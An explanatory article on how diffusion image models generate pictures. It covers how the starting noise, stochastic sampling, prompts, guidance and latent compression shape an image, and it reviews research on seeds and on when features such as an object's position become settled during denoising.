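# Explaining diffusion-model images by their noise, denoising path, guidance and latent space

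## How does a diffusion model turn noise into an image?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise. It starts with an array of random numbers and, over a series of steps, turns them into a picture, usually one that matches a written prompt. *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to non-equilibrium thermodynamics and dates its rapid spread from 2020. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) calls diffusion the de facto approach to making high-resolution images and video from text.

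Suppose someone types "a dog on a beach" and gets a picture with the dog on the left, a position the prompt didn't specify. Several things could have put it there. Perhaps dogs stood on the left in more of the training photographs, and training encoded that tendency in the network's weights, the numbers it computes with. The starting noise, the random array the process begins with, may have made that side more likely. Some procedures add more random noise along the way, and one of those later draws could have shifted the dog to the left. The prompt may also have had an effect, since "beach" tends to produce a certain kind of composition. Guidance, a setting that strengthens the prompt's effect at every step, could have moved the dog, and so could the sampler settings, which determine how many steps the program takes and at which levels of noise.

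For some models, all of these factors are public. The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, an image model that anyone can download after accepting its licence, lists the settings for one picture of a cat holding a sign. It gives the prompt, a size of 1024 by 1024 pixels, a guidance setting of 3.5, 50 steps, and a seed of 0, which fixes the starting noise. With the weights and the code, these settings are enough to reproduce the picture. To work out which factor put the cat where it is, one also has to know how each factor affects the image.

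### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training begins by adding noise to a finished image y. The noise is an independent random number for each pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, called the noise level. The image looks grainy when σ is small and becomes unrecognisable when σ is large. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, used noise levels from 0.002 to 80 for image data with a standard deviation of about 0.5. At a noise level of 80, a noisy photograph is practically indistinguishable from pure noise, which is why generation can start from pure noise.

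The network receives the noisy image x = y + n together with σ, and returns an array D(x,σ) of the same size. Training adjusts the weights to make the average of

‖D(y + n, σ) − y‖²

as small as possible over many images, noise samples and noise levels. The network cannot recover y exactly, because many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The output with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all those candidates, each weighted by how probable it is given x. This average is the denoised estimate. Some models output an estimate of the noise instead, which comes to the same thing, since the estimated noise is just x − D.

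The average looks blurred at high noise and sharp at low noise, where a single candidate dominates. Karras and colleagues worked out the ideal estimate for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and at high noise it approached the mean of the whole collection. Most of the change from blurred to sharp happened within a fairly narrow band of noise levels.

For a finite training set y₁, y₂, … they also give the ideal denoiser as a formula, where N(x; yᵢ, σ²) stands for the density at x of a normal distribution centred on training image yᵢ:

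D(x,σ) = Σ N(x; yᵢ, σ²) yᵢ / Σ N(x; yᵢ, σ²)

A network that matched the formula perfectly would finish every run on one of its training images. Esser and colleagues attribute new images to the way neural networks approximate and generalise. So part of the explanation for any new image is how the network departs from the exact optimum of its training objective.

### From one noise level to the next

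Once the network can estimate the clean image, a separate program, the sampler, uses it to generate. The sampler draws starting noise at the highest noise level and then follows an equation that tells it how the state x should change as σ falls:

dx/dσ = (x − D(x,σ))/σ

The numerator is the estimated noise, and dividing by σ scales it to unit size. If σ drops by a small amount, x loses that amount of its estimated noise. Written as a single step from σ to a lower level σ′, the rule becomes

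x′ = D + (σ′/σ)(x − D)

Each step keeps the denoised estimate D and shrinks the estimated noise. A step from σ = 10 to σ = 8 keeps 80 percent of the estimated noise, which moves x a fifth of the way towards D. A step straight to σ = 0 would move x all the way to D.

Removing all the noise in one step would produce a blur, because the first denoised estimate is close to an average of everything that fits the prompt. After a small step, the state is a little less noisy, fewer clean images remain plausible, and the next estimate is a little more definite. Repeating this gives a sequence of noisy states from starting noise to finished image, called the denoising path or trajectory. Since D keeps changing, the path curves, and a sampler that takes few steps follows it less accurately. Karras and colleagues reduced that error by computing a second estimate at the end of each step and averaging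 the two directions. With this method, their models needed 35 network evaluations for a CIFAR-10 image. The step settings also affect the image, because different lists of noise levels approximate the same curve slightly differently.

A sampler of this kind is deterministic. The only randomness is in the starting noise, so the same noise, prompt and settings give the same image. The sampler can also run backwards, from a real photograph to the noise that would generate it.

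A stochastic sampler adds new noise while denoising. In Karras and colleagues' version, each step first raises the noise level slightly, from σ to σ̂, by adding noise with standard deviation √(σ̂² − σ²), and then denoises from σ̂ down to the next level. A cap keeps the new noise from exceeding the noise already present. In theory, stochastic and deterministic samplers produce the same overall distribution of images. In practice, the added noise helps correct errors from earlier steps, but too much of it gradually removes detail. With their improved training, any added noise made results worse on CIFAR-10, but a moderate amount still helped on ImageNet, a larger and more varied dataset.

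With a deterministic sampler, only the starting noise is random. A stochastic sampler also adds random noise during denoising, so the dog on the beach may be on the left because of a draw at the twelfth step. A program that takes all its random numbers from one seeded generator will still repeat the picture exactly, but the seed now determines dozens of separate random arrays, any of which might have put the dog on the left.

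### Compressed latents and prompts

Most current models run this process on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, rather than on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a smaller array and a decoder turns that array back into pixels. They then ran diffusion on the smaller array, which took much less computation. "Latent space" has other meanings in this literature too. The equations above stay the same, with x now standing for a noisy latent.

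The decoder can also alter fine details of the image. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,096 ImageNet photographs with versions encoded and decoded by several autoencoders. The FLUX autoencoder, which keeps 16 numbers at each position of its latent, scored 31.1 decibels on a standard measure of pixel accuracy, against 25.0 for the early Stable Diffusion one. Neither reproduced the photographs exactly. An oddly rendered whisker may therefore come from the decoder, but the dog's position is almost certainly settled before the decoder runs.

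A text encoder, which is a pretrained language network, turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers. The denoised estimate then becomes an average over clean images that fit both the noisy state and the text. Early Stable Diffusion models used cross-attention to let the text influence the image, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. The model computes a query for each position in the image, compares it with a key for each piece of the prompt, and gives that position a mixture of the corresponding values, weighted by how well the query and keys match. The word "dog" can therefore strongly affect one region and barely affect another. Most systems also use classifier-free guidance, which pushes each step further in the direction that the prompt shifts the prediction.

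The text that reaches the encoder may not be what the user typed. *Z-Image* (Alibaba's Z-Image Team, 2025) uses a language model to expand the prompt before it is encoded. Given bare map coordinates, the language model identified the location as West Lake and supplied a description of the scene. Without that description, the image would have shown only the digits. If such a rewrite added "on the left" to a prompt for a dog, the added words, rather than the noise, would explain the dog's position.

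### From U-Nets to transformers

Until recently the denoising network was nearly always a U-Net, which shrinks the image through successive layers to a coarse summary and then expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Lakhani and colleagues reviewed 81 interpretability studies, collected in March 2025, and found that the vast majority of the models studied were U-Nets. The leading open models have since moved to transformers, the architecture behind large language models, which means much of the older evidence comes from a different kind of network than the one these models use.

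A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small patches and treats each as a token, as a language model treats a piece of a word. In Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues gave text and image tokens separate weights but joined them in a single attention operation, so information flows both ways. FLUX.1 starts with similar blocks, followed by 38 in which text and image share weights, then discards the text tokens and decodes the image tokens. Z-Image puts all its tokens into one sequence almost from the start. The text tokens in these transformers change in response to the image, whereas the encoded prompt in a U-Net with cross-attention stays fixed. This makes it harder to isolate what the word "beach" contributed in a transformer.

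The training recipe changed as well, to flow matching. A flow-matching model learns from mixtures of an image y and noise ε along a straight line,

z = (1 − t)y + tε

with t running from 0 to 1, and it predicts the velocity ε − y. (The Z-Image Team number t the other way round.) This looks like a different process, but very little separates the two. If v is the predicted velocity, the denoised estimate is z − tv. Dividing z by 1 − t gives y plus noise of standard deviation t/(1 − t), which is the earlier set-up with σ = t/(1 − t). *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics with Respect to Data Geometries and Denoisers* (2024) rewrites the flow-matching equation in terms of σ and arrives at the same pull towards the denoised estimate. *ConceptAttention* (2025) simply calls both kinds diffusion models, and that usage is common.

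Flow matching trains on straight lines that each join an image to its own sample of noise, but many such lines pass near any given point, and the network outputs their average direction, so the path it generates still bends. Batifol and colleagues report that sampling a flow-matching model with guidance usually takes 50 to 250 network evaluations. The straight lines alone also didn't make flow matching the best method. Esser and colleagues trained 61 variants on two datasets and ranked them by image quality and match to the prompt. Plain flow matching had an average rank of 5.67, behind an older noise-prediction recipe at 2.88. The top variant, with an average rank of 1.54, was a flow-matching version that spent more of its training on intermediate noise levels. Karras and colleagues had concentrated training there two years earlier, reasoning that at very high noise the right answer is close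 to the dataset average and at very low noise there is hardly anything left to remove.

### Which models can be examined

Three families of open models suit this kind of study in 2026. FLUX.1 [dev] has 12 billion parameters and was trained with guidance distillation, which builds the effect of guidance into the weights. *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026) uses this model in an editing method that estimates the clean latent in one step from the predicted velocity. Stable Diffusion 3.5 comes in versions with 8.1 and 2.5 billion parameters. In *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, Stability AI warns that one prompt may give more varied results from seed to seed, and says this is intentional, to keep a wide range of styles in the model. Z-Image has about 6 billion parameters and needs roughly 100 network evaluations per image, which is consistent with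 50 steps of two evaluations each, one with the prompt and one without.

All three also have faster versions, which leave fewer denoising steps to examine. Z-Image-Turbo needs 8 evaluations, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo needs 4 steps. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) starts from Z-Image-Turbo and trains a generator that goes from noise to image in one step, so there is no denoising path to examine.

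With open weights, a researcher can hold the starting noise fixed and change one word of the prompt, save every noisy state, or read and alter the internal activations, the values computed inside the network at a single step. Outsiders can do none of this with a closed system. The Z-Image Team describe Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 as black boxes, and users of such services get an image with no record of how it was made. Batifol and colleagues note that some image editors inside large multimodal systems are autoregressive, meaning that they produce an image piece by piece, so outsiders may not know whether the equations here apply.

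### A model with two possible images

Much of this is clearer in a case small enough to solve by hand. Each "image" is one number, and the data contain only −1 and +1, equally often. Here −1 can stand for the dog on the left and +1 for the dog on the right. Karras and colleagues sketch denoising paths for this dataset, and *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) works out its density after noise is added.

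Given a noisy value x at noise level σ, how probable is it that the clean value was +1? The two values are equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule

P(+1 | x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) / [exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) + exp(−(x + 1)²/2σ²)]

Multiply out the squares. The terms in x² and the constants are the same everywhere and cancel, which leaves

P(+1 | x) = exp(x/σ²) / [exp(x/σ²) + exp(−x/σ²)]

The denoised estimate is the average of the two candidates, (+1) · P(+1 | x) + (−1) · P(−1 | x), and therefore

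D(x,σ) = [exp(x/σ²) − exp(−x/σ²)] / [exp(x/σ²) + exp(−x/σ²)] = tanh(x/σ²)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1, with tanh(0) = 0. When σ is large, x/σ² is small and the estimate is near 0, which is the mean of the data but never occurs in it. This is the toy version of the blur. When σ is small, the estimate is close to −1 or +1. *Phase-aware Training Schedule Simplifies Learning in Flow-Based Generative Models* (2024) gives the general form, which still contains tanh, for two clusters of data in any number of dimensions.

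Now run the deterministic sampler. Its step rule says that the new x is a weighted average of the old x and tanh(x/σ²). Those two numbers always have the same sign, so their average has that sign too, and no step can carry x across zero. Here is a run that starts at x = 4 with σ = 5 and takes four steps:

| Noise level σ | State x | Denoised estimate D | P(+1 given x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
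| 2 | 1.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 0.999 | | |

Starting at −4 reverses the signs of x and D throughout the table, and the result is −0.999. The sign of the starting noise determines whether the result is near 1 or −1. Smaller steps near the end can bring it arbitrarily close to 1 or −1.

Percentiles also show where the point ends. In one dimension, a deterministic flow keeps every point at the same percentile of its distribution, a fact that Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. The start at x = 4 lies at about the 79th percentile of the starting noise, so it must end at about the 79th percentile of the data. Everything above the 50th is +1, so the point ends at +1.

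In the first row of the table, the deterministic sampler is already certain to finish at +1, even though the denoised estimate is only 0.16 and the probability of +1 is only 0.58. The 0.58 is the share of clean values equal to +1 among all those that could have been noised into x = 4. A stochastic sampler that exactly reverses the noising process would finish at +1 from this state 58 percent of the time, depending on its later random draws. A faint or undecided denoised estimate early in a deterministic run therefore doesn't mean the result is still open.

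For real images, the starting noise still determines the outcome if the sampler is deterministic and the prompt and settings are fixed. But the boundary between starting noise that puts the dog on the left and starting noise that puts it on the right is now a surface in a space of many thousands of dimensions, rather than a single point at zero, and nobody has a formula for it.

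## How much of the image does the starting noise decide?

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise fully determines the image, but that alone doesn't explain why a dog in the image is on the left. To measure how much the noise matters, researchers generate images from many seeds and compare them. If the dog is on the left in 95 out of 100 images, the prompt and the training data account for most of its position, and the particular noise accounts for little. If it is on the left in only 50, the noise explains why it ended up there in this image.

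### Forty-six million images

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) describes such a comparison across 46,104,576 images, generated by running 22,512 prompts with every seed from 0 to 1,023 in two models. Stable Diffusion 2.0 denoises over many steps, while SDXL Turbo goes from noise to image in one. Both are U-Nets and predate the leading open models' move to transformers. A captioning model wrote 20,000 of the prompts as long descriptions of photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Another 1,632 came from a public benchmark. The last 880 combined 40 objects with 22 modifiers, as in "a red truck", to test how small changes in wording affect the image.

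The researchers then trained a classifier to work out from an image alone which of the 1,024 seeds had produced it. Random guessing would be right about 0.1 percent of the time. After six passes through the training images, the classifier was right on 99.99 percent of test images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 99.96 percent of those from SDXL Turbo.

So each seed leaves a recognisable mark, but the classifier's accuracy doesn't measure how much of the picture that mark takes up. The classifier could be relying on a faint texture that no viewer would notice. Heat maps of the regions that most influenced it were inconclusive. The researchers flipped training images left to right at random, so the classifier can't have relied much on whether a seed tends to put objects on the left or the right.

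They looked for visible effects separately. For layout, they used the 880 short prompts and recorded the position, size and depth of the object in each image. A seed tended to put a horse in roughly the same place whichever adjective came before "horse", and the size and depth of a bowl were similarly stable. This is good evidence that the starting noise influences layout across small changes in wording. It doesn't show whether a seed that puts a horse on the left would also put a bowl there.

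Some seeds affected style across many prompts. Certain seeds in Stable Diffusion 2.0 tended to give greyscale pictures, and others added borders, often as horizontal bars at the top and bottom. Seed 0 occasionally produced a thick dark border on the left. In SDXL Turbo, some seeds often produced a white sky. In a version of Stable Diffusion 2.0 that fills in a masked part of a photograph, some seeds tended to insert stray lettering when the model was supposed to replace an object with a clear background.

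To compare quality, they calculated the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, for each seed. FID compares two sets of images. A pretrained recognition network turns every image into a list of features, and each set then has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. The distance is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Two sets with the same mean and covariance score 0, so a lower score means that the generated images are statistically closer to real photographs. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, 10,000 images from seed 469 scored 21.60 and 10,000 from seed 696 scored 31.97, the best and worst results among the 1,024 seeds. The ranking largely held up on another 10,000 prompts, so luck in the choice of prompts can't explain it.

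Part of that gap probably comes from variety. Using one seed for every prompt gives all the images the same tendencies, and the covariance term in FID penalises a set with too little variation. Random seeds scored 19.33 on a separate set of 10,000 prompts, better than the best single seed. Drawing only from 65 seeds that had ranked well on both FID and a measure of human preference improved the score by only about 0.3 points, to 19.05.

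### What the seed-swap test can show

A seed can set both the starting noise and the noise added later, so *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* includes a seed-swap test to separate their effects. The researchers started Stable Diffusion 2.0 with one seed and switched to another at an early, middle or late step, using seeds 0 and 1. The content followed the first seed, and they saw no effect from the switch. They concluded that the starting noise largely controls the content and that noise added later has no visible impact.

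The test used 40 steps of DDIM, a sampler that can be either deterministic or stochastic. In the notation used so far, a DDIM step from noise level σ to a lower level σ′ is

x′ = D + √(σ′² − s²) · (x − D)/σ + s·z, with s = η · σ′ · √(1 − σ′²/σ²)

Here z is fresh random noise with standard deviation 1, and η controls how much of it the sampler adds. At η = 1 the step matches DDPM, an older stochastic sampler. At η = 0 the last term vanishes, leaving the deterministic step rule.

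The researchers don't report their value of η. They used the Diffusers software library, and documentation from its maintainer, Hugging Face, gives a default of 0. Hugging Face's *Denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM)*, a page for an older version of the library, lists the same default. If the researchers kept the default, the sampler drew no random numbers after the start. Changing the seed halfway through would then have had no effect, and the test couldn't have detected even a large influence of later noise.

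In the model with two possible images, the deterministic run that started at x = 4 with σ = 5 moved to 1.70 at σ = 2, and every repeat would do the same. With η = 1, the same step gives a random result with mean 0.77 and standard deviation 1.83. About 34 percent of runs cross zero on that step alone, which no deterministic run can do, so with a stochastic sampler the outcome can stay undecided between left and right for longer.

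A test could settle this for real images by setting η to 1, keeping the starting noise fixed, and changing only the later noise draws. It would also need many prompts and a measure such as the object's position, because comparing two seeds by eye could easily miss a moderate effect.

The study probably set η to 0. If so, the seed changed only the starting noise in Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the differences in layout, style and FID between seeds came from that noise. The same is true of SDXL Turbo, which has no later steps in which to add noise.

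### Different networks, nearly the same image

In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether each network learns its own arbitrary pairing of noise and images. They gave the same starting noise to different models trained on CIFAR-10. The models included U-Nets and a transformer, with different training objectives and noise schedules. Some had learned from scratch and others from an existing model. All the samplers were deterministic.

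The images came out nearly the same. To measure the agreement, the researchers scored each pair's similarity with a network built to detect copied images, then counted how often the score exceeded 0.6. Scores above 0.4 indicate a strong visual resemblance. Among seven models, the least similar pair scored above 0.6 for about 70 percent of starting noises. The researchers found no such agreement among generative adversarial networks or variational autoencoders, two older kinds of image generator that also turn random numbers into pictures.

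The training objective explains much of the difference. A generative adversarial network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and many pairings of noise and images would satisfy that goal. A diffusion model has less freedom because its objective has only one best denoised estimate for each noisy state, which depends only on the noise level and the distribution of clean images. A network of any architecture that learns to denoise −1 and +1 well has to approximate tanh(x/σ²), and will therefore take x = 4 to +1.

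Networks trained on real photographs depart from the exact optimum of their training objective when they generate new images, so if they agree, they must all depart from it in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that models agree in two situations. When the training set was small relative to the network, the models memorised it, and their outputs matched those of the exact formula for the optimum. As the training set grew, the models stopped reproducing their training images. With enough data they agreed again, this time on images that were not in the training set.

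Two further experiments suggest that the models then share the distribution behind the training images. In the first, the researchers trained networks on samples from a mixture of normal distributions, for which they could calculate the correct answer. The networks came closer to that answer as the number of samples grew. In the second, they trained one diffusion model only on a large set of images generated by another. Given the same starting noise, the two models produced matching pictures 80 percent of the time.

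Zahra Kadkhodaie, Florentin Guth, Eero Simoncelli and Stéphane Mallat trained two networks on non-overlapping subsets of the same dataset. When each subset had enough images, the networks learned nearly the same denoiser.

The map from noise to image therefore depends largely on the data distribution, and much less on any one network. The noise that put the dog on the left is one point on this map, and the training data largely determined which points produce a dog on the left. A second model trained on similar photographs would probably put the dog on the left again if given the same noise. The noise and the training data both help explain the dog's position, and giving more credit to one doesn't require giving less to the other.

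Zhang and colleagues found that models generating a requested class of object produced matching images when given the same class and the same noise. A model with no class input matched them only when it happened to produce the same kind of object. The image therefore depends on the prompt as well as the starting noise. For ImageNet, which is more varied, the researchers lowered the similarity threshold to 0.4.

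Agreement also weakened when the researchers used the models to fill in missing parts of photographs. Models of the same type, U-Net or transformer, still gave similar results, but agreement between the two types dropped notably. One explanation they suggest is that the filling-in procedure produces noisy states unlike those in training. The training data would no longer determine the right answer for such states, so the architecture would matter more.

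A seed does not necessarily carry over from one image generator to another. Two programs may turn seed 0 into different arrays. Even if the arrays are identical, models with different autoencoders run diffusion in different compressed spaces, so the same numbers represent different things.

### Choosing a better start

If some starting noises suit a prompt better than others, using a better one can improve the image. The simplest method tries many noises and keeps the one that produces the best image. Other methods begin with one random noise and adjust it, either by optimising it for each prompt or by using a network trained to predict a better version, often called golden noise.

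In *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues compared several of these methods, including their own, Anchoring, on SDXL, an older U-Net model. They generated four images for each of the 553 prompts in GenEval, a benchmark that checks for things like the right number of objects. InitNO optimises the noise separately for each prompt, and NPNet is a trained noise predictor. The table gives the percentage of correct images in three of the six categories, and the average over all six.

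| Starting noise | One object | Counting | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random noise | 99.7 | 30.3 | 11.0 | 55.9 |
| NPNet | 99.4 | 36.9 | 13.5 | 58.1 |
| InitNO | 99.7 | 37.8 | 16.0 | 58.5 |
| Anchoring | 100.0 | 44.4 | 13.8 | 60.7 |

Better starting noise can help with tasks the model sometimes gets right, but it can't supply an ability the model mostly lacks. The choice of noise barely matters for a single object, because SDXL nearly always draws it. It matters more for counting, which SDXL usually gets wrong with ordinary noise. None of the methods helped much with position. Even with the best of them, SDXL placed two objects as requested in only 16 percent of images.

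Anchoring is a less direct test of ordinary noise than the table suggests. It makes a rough image that fits the prompt, refines it with the diffusion model, then adds noise up to the starting level. That level is high but finite, so a faint trace of the image survives. Wang and colleagues tested whether this trace matters by using starts made for the wrong prompt. With their full method, which also corrects the image during denoising, those starts scored 59.85, almost the same as ordinary noise (59.87). Starts made for the right prompt scored 63.36, so the gain depends on content the method put into the start. Anchoring alone also made images of the same prompt slightly more alike.

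In *Golden RPG*, Li (2026) used NPNet's noise in a system that gives each region of the image its own prompt. Over 220 prompts, a standard measure of how well image and text match rose by only 0.6 percent on average, and 38 percent of the images scored worse than they had without NPNet's noise. Li attributes these results to NPNet condensing the whole prompt into one summary, which helps the main subject at the expense of the others.

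Starting noise also matters in models that generate human movement from text. In *Retrieving and Refining Winning Noise Tickets for Diffusion-Based Motion Generation*, Ota, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well four fixed starting noises worked for different groups of prompts. Each noise worked better for some groups than for others, most clearly for particular directions of movement and parts of the body. Because the researchers rescaled the scores for each noise separately, the comparison shows which prompts a noise worked better for, but not by how much.

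The researchers also ran three prompts, for walking, running and jumping, with 1,000 noises each. For some prompts, only a small share of the noises worked very well, while for others the results were more spread out. With no prompt, some noises produced a meaningful movement and others a static pose. The researchers suggest that motion models are especially sensitive to the starting noise because they train on roughly 15,000 examples, while image models train on billions of images.

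Their method generates 10,000 movements without a prompt, stores each one with its starting noise, and later picks the noise whose movement best matches the requested text. If a fraction p of noises suits a prompt, the chance that at least one of N noises suits it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If one noise in a thousand suits the prompt, 1,000 stored noises have a 63 percent chance of including a suitable one, and 10,000 will almost certainly include one.

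The chosen noises produced movements that matched the text even when the researchers ran the model without a prompt. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, with a deterministic sampler, the method largely finds a suitable movement in the store and generates it again. The four fixed noises are better evidence that a preference persists when there is a prompt.

The evidence that a learned start helps is weaker for video. In *Does Semantic Noise Initialization Transfer from Images to Videos?*, Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an NPNet-style predictor for a video model. They generated videos from 100 prompts with five seeds each, once from ordinary noise and once from the predictor's adjusted version of the same noise, keeping everything else fixed. With the adjusted noise, the main measure of movement over time rose from 0.0770 to 0.0787, while two measures of picture quality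 fell slightly. If the predictor had no effect, a difference in the movement measure at least that large would occur about 17 percent of the time.

The result may be weak because the predictor did not learn a stable way to improve the noise. In this model, its adjustments changed the noise by about 11 percent of its size, but for a given prompt they pointed in quite different directions from one seed to the next. In a second video model, they were smaller and more consistent. The negative result applies to only one way of adjusting the noise, and different random starts can still produce very different videos from the same prompt.

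### Why average scores barely change

If the start matters this much, one would expect benchmark scores to depend on the seed. Often they hardly do. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPrompter*, tested a method for rewriting prompts and repeated part of the evaluation with five seeds. The benchmark has 1,060 prompts and 8,182 yes-or-no questions about whether the image contains what the prompt asked for, which a vision-language model answers. With the original prompts, FLUX.1 [dev] averaged 79.7 percent, and the standard deviation across seeds was only 0.21 points. (The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are harder to use, because the same baseline scores 60.9 in this test and 67.5 in the main results.)

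Wu and colleagues give two reasons for the stability. Random variation averages out over more than a thousand prompts, and the seed may change the layout without changing whether the requested content appears.

The first reason is easier to see if the score for prompt p with seed s is split into four parts:

score = overall average + effect of p + effect of s + effect of the particular pair

Every seed is used with the same prompts, so differences between the seeds' averages can't come from the prompts alone. The particular pairing of seed and prompt can have a large effect on any one image. For example, the same prompt may produce two cats with one seed and three with another. But a seed that gives a worse result for one prompt may give a better one for the next, so these effects mostly cancel when averaged over prompts. If they are independent, their contribution to the average shrinks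 in proportion to 1/√P, where P is the number of prompts. Averaging over many prompts therefore leaves mainly the effects that a seed has on most of them.

FLUX's stable average is weak evidence about single images, because many answers could change with the seed and leave the average almost the same. The spread of 0.21 points is about 17 questions out of 8,182. If N answers changed at random with the seed, like coin tosses, the number of correct ones would have a standard deviation of ½√N, which is about 17 when N is nearly 1,200. So about one question in seven could depend entirely on the seed, and the average would still be this stable. The true number is probably lower, since answers about the same image tend to change together.

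It also helps to explain the wide range of FID scores, which come from thousands of prompts too. A seed that often adds a border or removes the colour does so across many prompts, so averaging doesn't cancel the effect. FID is sensitive to such effects, but checking whether a picture contains a truck is not. The FID scores of 21.60 and 31.97 are also the extremes among 1,024 seeds, and five seeds would be unlikely to include either.

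Variation between seeds matters most when even one bad image is a problem. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) found that concepts developers had tried to erase from image models can return under ordinary random starting noise, so a check with one fixed seed can be misleading.

For the dog on the beach, a benchmark of this kind would check whether the picture contains a dog and whether the dog is on a beach. If one seed puts the dog on the left and another puts it on the right, both images get full marks.

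## At what point in denoising is each feature settled?

In the model with two possible images, −1 and +1, suppose the noisy state has reached x = 1. A stochastic sampler that exactly reverses the noising process will finish at +1 with probability

P(+1 | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x/σ²))

This is the earlier formula after dividing top and bottom by exp(x/σ²). The probability is about 56 percent at σ = 3, 88 percent at σ = 1 and 99.97 percent at σ = 0.5. At σ = 3 the run could still finish at either value, but by σ = 0.5 it will almost certainly finish at +1. The deterministic sampler always finishes at +1 because it never crosses zero.

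When it becomes certain that the dog will be on the left depends on the sampler. With a stochastic sampler, the dog could still end up on either side early in denoising, but below some noise level, later random draws almost never move it. That noise level is the commitment time for the dog's position. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise already determines the position, but one can still ask how late a change to the state or the prompt could have moved the dog, and many papers call that commitment too.

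### The unstable midpoint

Consider a state very close to zero in the two-image model. For small u, tanh(u) is close to u, so the denoised estimate is about x/σ² and the deterministic sampler's equation becomes

dx/dσ ≈ x(1 − 1/σ²)/σ

As σ falls, x shrinks towards zero while σ is above 1, where the bracket is positive, and moves away from zero once σ is below 1, where the bracket is negative. The solution is proportional to σ·exp(1/(2σ²)), which is smallest at σ = 1. A small positive x at σ = 5 shrinks by about two thirds by σ = 1, then grows more than fivefold by σ = 0.4.

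Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. The equation is symmetric between −1 and +1, and a state at exactly zero stays there, but below σ = 1 even a tiny displacement moves it to one side. Any resting point satisfies x = tanh(x/σ²). With u = x/σ² and κ = 1/σ², this becomes u = κ tanh(u), which has only the solution u = 0 until κ exceeds 1, when two more appear. Lu and Tang (2026), in *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance*, describe an earlier analysis of coupled diffusion models that found the same equation and threshold.

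The threshold depends partly on the coordinates used to describe the process. Many models shrink the image as they add noise, so that the total variance stays about the same. Bozorgnia (2026), in *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem*, shows that in those coordinates the midpoint is unstable for the deterministic sampler at every noise level, so its stability does not change at σ = 1. Under the average pull of the stochastic sampler, frozen at a single instant, the midpoint becomes unstable at about σ = 1.19 in this example. With or without the shrinking, the distribution of noisy states changes from one hump to two at σ = 1. Papers have used the term "speciation time" for all of these thresholds.

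### Distance between the alternatives

In the two-image model, the critical noise level equals the distance from the midpoint to either image. Real images differ in thousands of numbers, so small differences can add up to a large distance. If two kinds of CIFAR-10 picture each differ from their midpoint by only 0.05 in each of their 3,072 numbers, the distance is 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.8. Commitment then happens around σ = 2.8, when the noise on each number is about 55 times the difference. No single number is useful on its own at that noise level, but a network that combines all of them can still tell the two kinds apart. A broad feature can therefore settle while the noisy state still looks like static.

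Giulio Biroli and colleagues turned this into a general formula, which *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) gives as

t = ½ log Λ

Here Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the images vary most. Time t measures how long noise has been added, and σ² = e^(2t) − 1, so for large Λ the formula puts speciation near σ = √Λ. The first commitment therefore comes when the noise is about as large as the data's variation in its most variable direction.

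The formula works when the classes separate along that direction, but two classes could have the same average image and differ only in how neighbouring pixels vary together. A more general criterion places speciation where the average log-odds between the classes, given the noisy state, become comparable to the typical fluctuation in those log-odds. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) locates the same window by finding where uncertainty about the class grows fastest as noise increases.

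Li and Chen (2024) proved bounds on such windows in *Critical windows*. They consider adding noise to a picture, say of a brown cat, and then denoising it. After a little noise, denoising produces a brown cat again, but after a great deal, it can produce a picture of anything. In between, there may be a range of noise levels that erase the colour but not the species, so that denoising nearly always produces a cat, though not necessarily a brown one.

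For mixtures of well-behaved clusters and a perfect denoiser, Li and Chen show that the lower edge of the range depends mainly on the largest distance between brown cats and other cats, and the upper edge depends mainly on the smallest distance between a cat and anything else. Both edges grow with the logarithm of the distance when measured in t, so they are roughly proportional to the distances when measured in σ. If the cats lie within 10 units of one another and the nearest other animal is 100 units away, the range covers about a tenfold change in noise. If the cats are as far from one another as from other animals, the bounds don't guarantee any such range. For clusters nested inside larger clusters, Li and Chen prove that there is a sequence of windows, one for each sufficiently separated level.

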